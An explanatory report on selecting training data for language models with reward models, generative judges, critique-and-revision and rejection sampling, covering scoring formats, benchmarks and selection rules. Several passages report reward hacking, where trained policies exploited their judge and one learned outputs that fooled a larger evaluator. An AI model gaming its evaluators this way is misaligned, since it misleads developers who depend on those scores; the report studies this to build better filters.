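# Using generative judges and reward models to select training trajectories for language models

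## What the pipeline does and the terms it uses

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to continue a passage. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into something people can use as an assistant, a programmer or an agent. The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. Models can write answers faster and more cheaply than people can, but many of their answers are bad, so training a model on its own outputs or another model's requires a way to select the good ones.

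One pipeline uses two automatic graders. A reward model gives each output a numerical score, and a generative judge produces a written explanation of what is wrong with it. The language model then rewrites the output, the reward model scores the rewrite, and a fixed rule determines whether the result is added to the training set or discarded.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The policy is the model being trained. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of every action in each state. For a language model, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action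 is the next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of France is", a policy might give "Paris" a probability of 98% and spread the rest over other tokens.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. For a maths question that is a single answer with its working. For a coding agent it is every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every error message it got back, down to the final patch. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the policy's probabilities for each token:

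$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An agent's trajectory has extra factors for how the environment responds. Training changes only the policy's own factors.

A reward model is a trained network that gives a trajectory a single score without an explanation. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on self-training for reasoning, writes it as a learned function $r(x, y; \phi)$ from prompt and response to a continuous score, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a clear summary scores 1.5 and a muddled one 0.5, the model predicts that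 raters will choose the clear one about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them, so a raw score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or a choice. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the judge has to compare two assistants' answers, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. A typical output might read "B is better, because A ignores the deadline in the question", followed by the letter B.

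A verifiable reward is a score from a mechanical check. For example, a program gets 1 if it passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. Pan and colleagues classify both these checks and checks of an answer's format separately from learned reward models.

Developers use the same reward model for different purposes. *GRAM* (2025), a paper on general-purpose reward models, lists ranking a batch of outputs and guiding reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling is an example of ranking, in which developers keep the highest-scoring of n outputs. Selecting training data extends the ranking use. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring outputs instead of only showing them to a user.

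### One answer through the five steps

Take a prompt that asks why salt melts ice on a road. The scores here are invented, on an arbitrary scale.

1. Score. The policy answers: "Salt melts ice because it gives off heat as it dissolves." The reward model returns 0.3.
2. Explain. The judge writes a critique: "The main claim is wrong. Dissolving table salt takes in a little heat. Say how salt changes the freezing point of water, and when it stops working."
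3. Revise. The policy, with its first answer and the critique in view, writes: "Salt dissolves in the film of water on the ice and lowers its freezing point, so the ice melts at temperatures that would keep pure water frozen. Below about −21 °C it no longer works."
4. Re-score. The reward model returns 1.6 for the new answer.
5. Keep or discard. The acceptance rule asks for at least 1.0, and for a gain of at least 0.5 over the first attempt. The new answer meets both conditions and goes into the training set.

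The training example pairs the original prompt with the revised answer. It omits the wrong first answer and the critique, so the policy learns to give the better answer on the first try. If the revision had scored 0.6, the pipeline could have discarded it or put it through another round of critique and revision.

In step 2, the judge's critique may have little to do with what lowered the reward model's score. The reward model outputs no reasons for its score, and the judge has no access to its internals, so the critique is based on the judge's own assessment of what is wrong with the answer.

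In this report, revision means rewriting an output, as in step 3, and training means changing the policy's weights, which happens later. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, distinguishes the two by how long their effects last. In its example, a coding agent working on a bug report writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the errors and rewrites the patch. This improves one attempt but leaves the weights unchanged, so the same agent would make the same first mistake the next day. If developers then fine-tune the model on the successful and failed attempts, the weights change, and so does the agent's behaviour on every later task.

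### Why the outputs need a filter

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses in its training set, whether or not they are correct. Its objective is the sum of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples, which has no term for the correctness of $y$. A model trained on a thousand answers that contain the same arithmetic error will learn to make that error.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own worked solutions, keeping only those whose final answer matched an answer key. When they sampled more randomly to get more solutions, more of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on them did worse. On addition problems, the written working became meaningless. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it, and a check on the final answer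 lets all of those correct guesses through.

Many tasks lack even that check. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and no unit test can settle which poem is better the way a reference book can settle who is president of the United States. Summaries, advice, explanations and much of agents' work are more like the poem. For these tasks the reward model and the judge have to replace the missing check, and the policy can learn their preferences along with their good judgement. Tayal and colleagues call filter quality a "critical bottleneck" for this kind of training, especially when the same model writes and judges the outputs.

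### How this differs from reinforcement learning

Once the filter has done its work, every output in the set counts equally and every output outside it counts for nothing. Zelikman and colleagues show this in the formula for the training signal (the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights):

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

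Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's reasoning on question $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is its answer, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so a wrong attempt contributes nothing.

Reinforcement learning replaces the 1 or 0 with a graded weight proportional to the output's reward, which most methods measure against a baseline. Training makes outputs with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable, so the policy also learns from its failures.

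DeepSeekMath introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores each one. Each output's weight in the update, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, while limiting how far the policy can move.

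Suppose a policy writes four programs and one passes its tests. A filter keeps the one that passed, with weight 1, and discards the rest. Under GRPO, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, the policy learns nothing under either method, because the filter keeps no programs and every GRPO advantage is zero.

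Lambert concludes that reinforcement learning needs a far larger investment in infrastructure but still keeps outperforming the alternatives. It also needs safeguards against problems such as reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores from the reward model and low ones from people. Partly to limit this, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its family of open models, describes a reward with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Filtered training has a smaller advantage, which is that it produces a fixed set of texts that someone can read before any weights change, whereas reinforcement learning scores new outputs during training. The methods also work well together. Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the first rounds of Llama 2's preference training, then ran reinforcement learning on top in later rounds.

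### Where the parts came from

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, supplied the basic loop in March 2022. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning on a set of questions. They used an answer key, rather than a reward model or judge, to select the attempts with correct answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on those attempts and repeated the process, using the fine-tuned model to write the next round of reasoning. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint from the training example. GPT-J trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone and 73.0% for a GPT-3 model thirty times larger.

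Rejection sampling replaces the answer key with a reward model, so the method can be used for open-ended conversation. Several laboratories had used it before 2023, but *Llama 2* made it a central and public part of a major model's training. Meta sampled only from its largest chat model, which has 70 billion weights, and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced critique and revision. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their worked example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When prompted to criticise its response, the model describes the act as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and when prompted to rewrite it, the model advises against the idea.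 The cycle can repeat because the rewrite has the same form as the original response, and each round uses a principle drawn at random from a short written list. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions. They used scores only in a later reinforcement-learning stage, with a reward model that had learned to judge harm from an AI model's comparisons of responses.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest earlier method, which combined nearly all the parts of this pipeline. A model summarised Reddit posts, and paid annotators described the most important flaw in each summary. The model then wrote five revisions of each summary using that feedback. A language model judged whether each revision was an improvement that incorporated the feedback, and the probability it gave to "Yes" was the revision's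 score. The highest-scoring revision went into the training set.

Human raters preferred the model's revisions to its first drafts 59.4% of the time when the model was only told to improve the draft, 63.9% when it also had the feedback, and 69.1% when the scorer chose among the five revisions. If 50% means no preference, about half of the gain came from asking for another try. The scorer was weak. Its picks beat random picks 56% of the time, compared with 65% for a rule that picked the longest revision. An earlier version of the method, from 2022, chose the revision whose wording was closest to the feedback. This did no better than chance on the new data.

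The gain was even smaller after fine-tuning. GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time when the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 selected revisions, and 27.3% of the time when it was fine-tuned on the first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so chance could account for a fair part of the difference.

This design differs from the five-step pipeline in two ways. First, a generative judge replaces the human annotator. Scheurer and colleagues spent 40,000 dollars on data collection and human evaluation, and each new round of training would need new comments on new outputs. Second, the acceptance rule is different. Scheurer and colleagues kept the best of five revisions for every post, even when all five were poor, while a rule with a minimum score can reject all five.

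## Choosing the reward model and the judge

The pipeline runs its evaluators on every output the policy generates, so compute matters as well as accuracy. Judges use more compute than reward models, but they can also generate the critique that the revision step needs. Published rankings are a rough guide at best, because an evaluator that leads a benchmark can select worse training data than a lower-ranked one.

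### How a reward model produces a score

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. Developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public set of human comparisons, describes a reward model made this way from a Llama chat model with 70 billion weights.

Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, give the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

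$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the raters preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The clear summary scores 1.5 and the muddled one 0.5. If the raters preferred the clear one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If they preferred the muddled one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

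Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss never compares scores across prompts. A score of 1.0 could therefore be high for a poem and low for a proof, which is a problem if the acceptance rule sets a fixed minimum. The other condition in the salt example, a gain of at least 0.5 over the first attempt, avoids this problem because it compares two answers to one prompt. Under the formula, a gain of 0.5 means a rater would prefer the revision about 62% of the time. Mahan and colleagues describe a similar remedy from earlier work, which subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

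### How a judge produces a score

The fastest way to get a score from a judge is to skip the written assessment and use the probability of a "Yes", as Scheurer and colleagues did with their revised summaries. *GenSelect* (2025), a paper on choosing among several solutions, describes the same method for judging whether a maths solution is correct. A judge can also write an explanation first. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, the judge compares two answers in writing, and the score is the log-probability of the letter that names the winner.

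Alternatively, the judge writes a number and a program extracts it from the text, though extraction sometimes fails. In one set-up in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, the judge writes a whole number from 1 to 10. After three failed extractions, the program assigns a 5, the same score a mediocre answer would get.

Whole numbers also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a pipeline for making preference data, dealt with this by using the judge's probabilities for all five digits. Their judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each aspect they calculated

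$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of the digit $k$. Suppose the judge gives 5 a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, with the rest on 4. It would write 5 for both, but the scores are 4.9 and 4.6.

Melikidze and colleagues then tested whether the judge should reason before scoring. On 60,829 pairs with a known preference, it scored the preferred answer higher 76.7% of the time without reasoning and 73.5% with it. Reasoning also made it about 15 times slower. After reasoning, the judge usually put nearly all its probability on one digit, so 11.3% of the pairs ended in ties, compared with none without reasoning. Their measure counts every tie as a failure. If ties got half credit, the average result of breaking them at random, the judge would score 79.2% with reasoning, higher than without it. The experiment is good evidence for skipping reasoning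 to save time, but only weak evidence that reasoning makes judgments worse.

Other studies found that reasoning helps, at least with smaller judges. Mahan and colleagues asked an untrained model with 8 billion weights to choose between two answers. It was right 52% of the time when it answered directly, and 68% of the time when it reasoned first and they took a majority vote of 32 attempts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of the same size to imitate a larger model whose verdicts they treated as correct. Agreement with the larger model rose from 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning to 89.3 with about 980, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

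A pipeline with a revision step needs some written critiques, but developers can score every output without generating reasoning and ask for critiques only of the outputs they plan to revise.

### One output, a pair or a rubric

Suppose the policy has written eight answers to one prompt. The pointwise format scores each answer alone, which takes eight judge calls. The pairwise format compares two answers at a time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a paper on training with judges' scores, describes an exhaustive version that compares every pair twice, which takes 56 calls. A knockout tournament takes only seven, but its rounds have to run one after another. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies on eight outputs per prompt, the pairwise version took roughly six times as long as the pointwise one.

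Pairwise verdicts can depend on which answer comes first, so careful users run each comparison in both orders. Pairwise verdicts can also form a loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pointwise scores avoid both problems, although a judge's scores may still contradict its own pairwise verdicts. *FairJudge* (2026) describes how to train judges to avoid this contradiction by rewarding verdicts that match the two answers' reference scores.

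The more serious drawback of comparisons for a filter is that they don't measure absolute quality. If each answer's score is its win rate against the other seven, the eight scores average one half whether the answers are all excellent or all useless. Scheurer and colleagues' rule of keeping the best of five had the same weakness. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on people's maths solutions, recommends pointwise scoring for applications that need calibrated absolute judgments.

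A rubric splits the pointwise score into parts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge marks it as met ($z_j = 1$) or unmet ($z_j = 0$). The normalized score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for the salt question might give 3 points for explaining the freezing point, 2 for making no false claims and 1 for saying when salt stops working. An answer that omits only the last item scores 5/6, and the unmet criterion identifies what the policy should add. Grading two answers with the rubric also shows which is better and, unlike a pairwise verdict, which criteria each one met.

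The pipeline in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) scores each of eight candidates twice against the same rubric and averages the two scores. It then keeps the best and worst candidates as a training pair if their scores differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training a rubric judge doesn't require labels for each criterion. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one on ordinary preference pairs, rewarding the judge when it scores the preferred answer above the other answer's average.

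A rubric's usefulness depends on its criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a 2025 paper from DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own principles before judging difficult chat answers, and its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Accuracy reached 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. This shows what good criteria could achieve, but a developer shouldn't expect the same gain because the selection used the answer key. In the experiments at Meta, Liu and colleagues found that rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and a trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies trained against the improved judge still learned to exploit it.

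| Format | Judge calls for eight outputs | Main weakness | What a revision can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | None; eight cheap scores | Gives no reasons | Nothing beyond the score |
| Pointwise judge | 8 | Scores bunch together | A critique of that output |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | No absolute level | A comparison with another output |
| Knockout tournament | 7, over three rounds | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best output | A comparison with another output |
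| Pointwise judge with a rubric | 8, plus 1 to write the rubric | Misses whatever the criteria omit | A list of unmet criteria |

### Averaging several judgments

A judge that reasons in writing can give a different score each time it runs, and averaging several runs cancels some of this noise. In an early example, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek used a judge with 27 billion parameters that writes its own principles, applies them in a critique, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. They ran it up to 32 times per question, shuffling the answers each time, and added up the scores.

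Average accuracy across several reward-model benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled judgment, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32, so most of the gain came from the first eight. A small "meta" reward model was trained to predict which judgments were correct. Counting only the half it rated highest raised accuracy to 72.0% with eight judgments and 72.8% with 32.

These gains look somewhat larger than they should because the baseline used sampling, which adds randomness. When the same judge always took the most probable next token, it scored 69.9% in a single run. Compared with that score, 32 runs gained 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the meta reward model.

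Running an ordinary reward model repeatedly doesn't help, because the same input gives the same score. The DeepSeek researchers tested a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar score. Eight runs raised its accuracy only from 68.5% to 68.8%, and its scores hardly varied even though its critiques varied a lot. Averaging can't remove a judge's systematic preferences, such as a preference for long answers, because they affect every run.

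### Why a benchmark rank does not settle the choice

RewardBench 2 tests whether an evaluator can pick the best answers in areas such as factuality, maths and safety. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues chose scored 0.744, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion weights that led the ranking at the time, scored 0.839. The team still kept the judge, because labelling training data with the reward model's scores made the fine-tuned models significantly worse.

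The paper mentions this result from early experiments without giving figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also describes RewardBench 2 as highly correlated with later performance, which would make the result an exception to a general trend. The result is still a good reason to run a small training test before relying on the ranking.

The training method also affects which answers an evaluator must judge accurately. Melikidze and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. One selection method paired two strong answers, with average judge scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, and raised the policy's average benchmark score by 0.023. Another paired strong answers with weak ones, averaging 4.75 and 1.97, and raised the benchmark score by 0.127. For DPO, the evaluator therefore has to recognise clearly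 bad answers as well as good ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only the accepted answers, so accuracy at the top of the scale matters more.

Experiments at Meta provide a second case. A judge with 14 billion weights and no reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8 with the larger model, while a reasoning judge with 4 billion weights had 85.9. When Liu and colleagues used both kinds of judge for reinforcement learning, policies trained with the 14-billion-weight judge got ever higher scores from it while their scores from the larger model fell. Policies trained with the smaller reasoning judge scored highly with both, the opposite of what one would expect from the agreement scores. But these high scores were misleading, because at least one of those policies had learned to write outputs that fooled the larger model too.

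The choice also depends on how similar the task is to the training data. Mahan and colleagues trained reward models and judges on the same 61,000 comparisons. On new pairs from the same source, the reward models and the best judges were 73% to 74% accurate, but the trained judges did significantly better on unfamiliar tasks.

### Judging an agent's whole trajectory

Most reward-model benchmarks use single responses. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of complete agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same user request and set of tools, and the evaluator has to choose the better one. The tasks cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and situations where the available tools don't help.

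Wang and colleagues got about 70% of their trajectories by running several models on each task, which produced both successes and natural mistakes. For most of the rest, a language model made small edits to good trajectories, such as making the agent ignore a changed budget, but left the recorded tool calls intact. The researchers introduced other errors with fixed rules. A panel of language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones of similar length and style. A separate judge then compared the two directly, and they kept only the pairs where it also preferred the higher-scoring trajectory. Two people labelled 291 pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on safety refusals.

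The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%, and the best reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 69.21%. Guessing would give 50%. Results varied widely by category. On safety refusals, GPT-5 scored 84.8% and the reward models scored between 49% and 59%, although that category has only 51 pairs. On error recovery, where the mistake is plain from the log, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored slightly higher than every judge. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

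Accuracy held fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The judges' accuracy fell the most, probably because they process both trajectories at once, while reward models process one at a time. But few pairs can be that long, because the longest single trajectory has about 30,000 tokens and most are much shorter.

The results differ when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. In trajectories with more than 30 turns, judges averaged 65.8% and reward models 52.0%, a far wider gap than in short ones. Judges seem better at following a long sequence of actions, provided the text fits comfortably in their input. Because Wang and colleagues tested judges only on pairs, their results don't show whether a judge reading one long trajectory at a time would keep that advantage.

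Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, and they gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Filtering trajectories with these judges would pass their errors on to the policy.

Wang and colleagues also tested selection directly. An agent made four attempts at each task in BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, and each evaluator picked one. Random picks scored 49.3, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, almost half of the possible gain, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model reached 52.1. In this practical test, the evaluators ranked in the same order as on the evaluator benchmark.

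### What a best-of-eight tournament can show

A selection test of this kind takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate judge. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran one on creative writing, using three versions of a 30-billion-parameter judge.

Hong and colleagues trained the first version of the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. They trained the second by self-distillation, in which the judge learned to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself that also saw a human annotator's reason for preferring one answer. The third version learned from only 30% of the token positions. They left out the positions where the annotator's reason had most narrowed the range of likely next words, because they thought these teach the judge to memorise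 particular phrases.

Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote eight responses to each prompt. The judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament that began with four random pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each winner with a reference response.

| How they trained the judge | Average accuracy on two judge benchmarks | Win rate of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 80.3% | 55.6% |
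| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 61.2% |
| Self-distillation on selected positions | 82.5% | 63.2% |

The first two judges score almost the same on the benchmarks but are 5.6 points apart in the tournament, partly because the benchmark average mixes different skills. The judge trained by reinforcement learning did better on one of the maths tests and worse on chat, which is closer to creative writing than maths is.

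The tournament is close to how a judge would be used in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because its winners are the texts that would enter the training set. However, it does not measure the effects of training on them. Fine-tuning may keep little of the improvement, as Scheurer and colleagues found with their selected summaries. Over several rounds of training, the policy would also adapt to the judge's preferences and could start to exploit its mistakes. GLM-4.5-Air was not trained against these judges, so the tournament does not test how well they would hold up against such a policy. Hong and colleagues report no win rate for random picks, so the results rank the three judges but do not show how much any of them improves on chance. The grader is also a single language model, which may share some of the judges' preferences.

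### Which evaluator for which task

| Task | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Code with tests, or maths with known answers | The mechanical check, then a reward model or judge to rank what passes |
| Large volumes of short answers, with human comparisons from similar prompts | A reward model |
| A new kind of task with few comparisons | A judge, scoring each answer alone |
| Instructions with many separate requirements | A judge with a rubric |
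| Creative writing and other matters of taste | A judge trained on people's written reasons, in a knockout if only the best output matters |
| Refusing unsafe requests | A strong general-purpose judge |
| Agent trajectories with clear error messages | A reward model, with a judge for the planning |
| Very long trajectories | A judge reading one trajectory at a time, after a trial on examples of that length |

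Using both a reward model and a judge makes sense when the pipeline includes revision, since a reward model can't write the critique. The reward model can score every output, and the judge can read only those close to the threshold or worth revising. Using both also provides a check on each score, particularly if the two evaluators have different base models and training data. Outputs on which they disagree are worth having a person read. If the pipeline only ranks short answers and never revises them, one well-tested evaluator is usually enough, and the money saved can pay for more samples.

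## Sampling trajectories and keeping the best, whole or step by step

Developers need a selection rule to turn scores into a training set, such as a minimum score, a top share of the outputs for each prompt, or the single best of n. These rules can produce very different training sets from the same scores, especially on prompts the policy usually gets wrong. With agents, developers can also select one action at a time, or keep the good steps of a failed attempt.

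### What a minimum score trains towards

Suppose the filter accepts every output that scores at least $c$. The accepted outputs follow the policy's own distribution with the low-scoring part cut away:

$$p_c(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x,y) \ge c]}{Z_x}$$

$Z_x$ is the acceptance rate, the probability that an output for prompt $x$ passes. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the accepted outputs add up to one. Suppose a policy proves a theorem by induction 30% of the time, proves it by contradiction 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. If the filter accepts only the valid proofs, $Z_x$ is 0.4, and the accepted set is 75% induction and 25% contradiction. Filtering keeps the three-to-one ratio between the two methods and adds nothing the policy couldn't already write.

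The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over outputs drawn from $p$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all distributions that contain only accepted outputs, $p_c$ is the closest to the original policy. Its distance from the policy is $\log(1/Z_x)$, or 0.92 nats for the theorem.

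Fine-tuning on the accepted outputs moves the policy towards $p_c$. To see why, split the divergence between $p_c$ and the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, into two sums:

$$D(p_c \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p_c(y)\log p_c(y) - \sum_y p_c(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The first sum does not depend on the weights $\theta$. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss averaged over accepted outputs, so reducing that loss reduces the divergence. This divergence is called the forward KL because the target comes first. The result holds exactly only with unlimited samples, and the policy can overfit to a finite training set.

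The order of the two distributions matters. If the policy wrote only induction proofs, the forward KL would be infinite, because the target includes contradiction proofs, which the policy never writes. The reverse KL, $D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_c)$, would be only 0.29 nats. Kruszewski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward and a penalty for leaving the starting policy minimizes the reverse KL to a softened version of the same target, so dropping one kind of proof adds little to the loss. In theory, rejection-sampling fine-tuning should preserve more variety than this kind of reinforcement learning.

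If developers draw the same number of samples for every prompt and train on all that pass, most of the training examples come from prompts the policy already handles well. A prompt with an acceptance rate of 80% supplies 40 times as many examples as one with a rate of 2%.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n has no minimum score, so its effect depends on ranks. Let $u$ be an output's percentile among the policy's outputs for the same prompt, so that an output with $u = 0.9$ scores higher than 90% of them. The best of n samples falls below a percentile $t$ only if all n do, which has probability $t^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a random output, and the divergence from the original policy is

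$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate over a random output, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher, selection can at most make every answer "yes", a shift of 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

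The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, or $480\delta$ for n = 16. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, while short answers and near-certain ones don't. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the win rate is at most $n/(n+1)$. Wins are counted using the reward model's scores, so a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean the outputs are better. A large n also favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

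Most of the possible gain comes at small sample counts. Quadrupling the number of samples from 4 to 16 raises the maximum win rate by 14 points, while quadrupling it again to 64 adds only 4 more.

Suppose a threshold would accept a quarter of the policy's outputs for a prompt. Keeping only the accepted outputs moves the policy 1.39 nats, more than best-of-4 does, and these outputs beat a random one 87.5% of the time. But with four samples, there is a 32% chance that none passes. The threshold then leaves the prompt out, whereas best-of-4 still trains on the best of the four failed outputs.

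### What each rule does to hard prompts

Lambert illustrates the choice with five prompts and four scored outputs for each:

| Prompt | Scores of its four outputs | Best for the prompt | Among the top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

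Both rules keep five outputs, but the overall ranking takes two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. A fixed threshold of 0.7 gives the same result. Leaving out prompt 5 is right if it is hard and its answers are wrong. But a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the answers to prompt 5 may be fine despite their low scores.

A correctness check makes the scores comparable, but hard prompts still drop out. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used set of filtered maths solutions and found that it contained no generated solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. The hardest level had the most problems in the original problem set but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

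If each sample is acceptable with probability $Z_x$, the probability of getting at least one acceptable output from $N$ samples is $1 - (1 - Z_x)^N$. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples include a solution 15% of the time and 100 samples 87% of the time. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which studies models that reorder lists of recommendations, the filter required, among other things, that the right item come first. With eight samples per prompt, the smaller model's training set covered only 1,940 of 6,000 prompts.

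Tong and colleagues addressed this by sampling until each problem had enough correct solutions or reached a limit on attempts. One version collected 40 correct solutions per problem. The other set quotas in proportion to difficulty, measured by how often a 7-billion-parameter model failed, with up to 192 solutions for the hardest problems. Models trained on these sets beat models trained on an ordinary filtered set of the same size, about 590,000 examples, across six maths benchmarks. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler schedule of 2, 10 or 100 attempts, depending on difficulty.

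Extra sampling is safest when the filter is very accurate. Suppose a filter accepts every good output and 2% of bad ones. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, about 2% of the accepted outputs are bad, but if it solves the prompt 1% of the time, about two-thirds are bad. A developer who samples hard prompts heavily and filters with a weak judge may therefore collect mostly bad outputs that the judge wrongly accepted.

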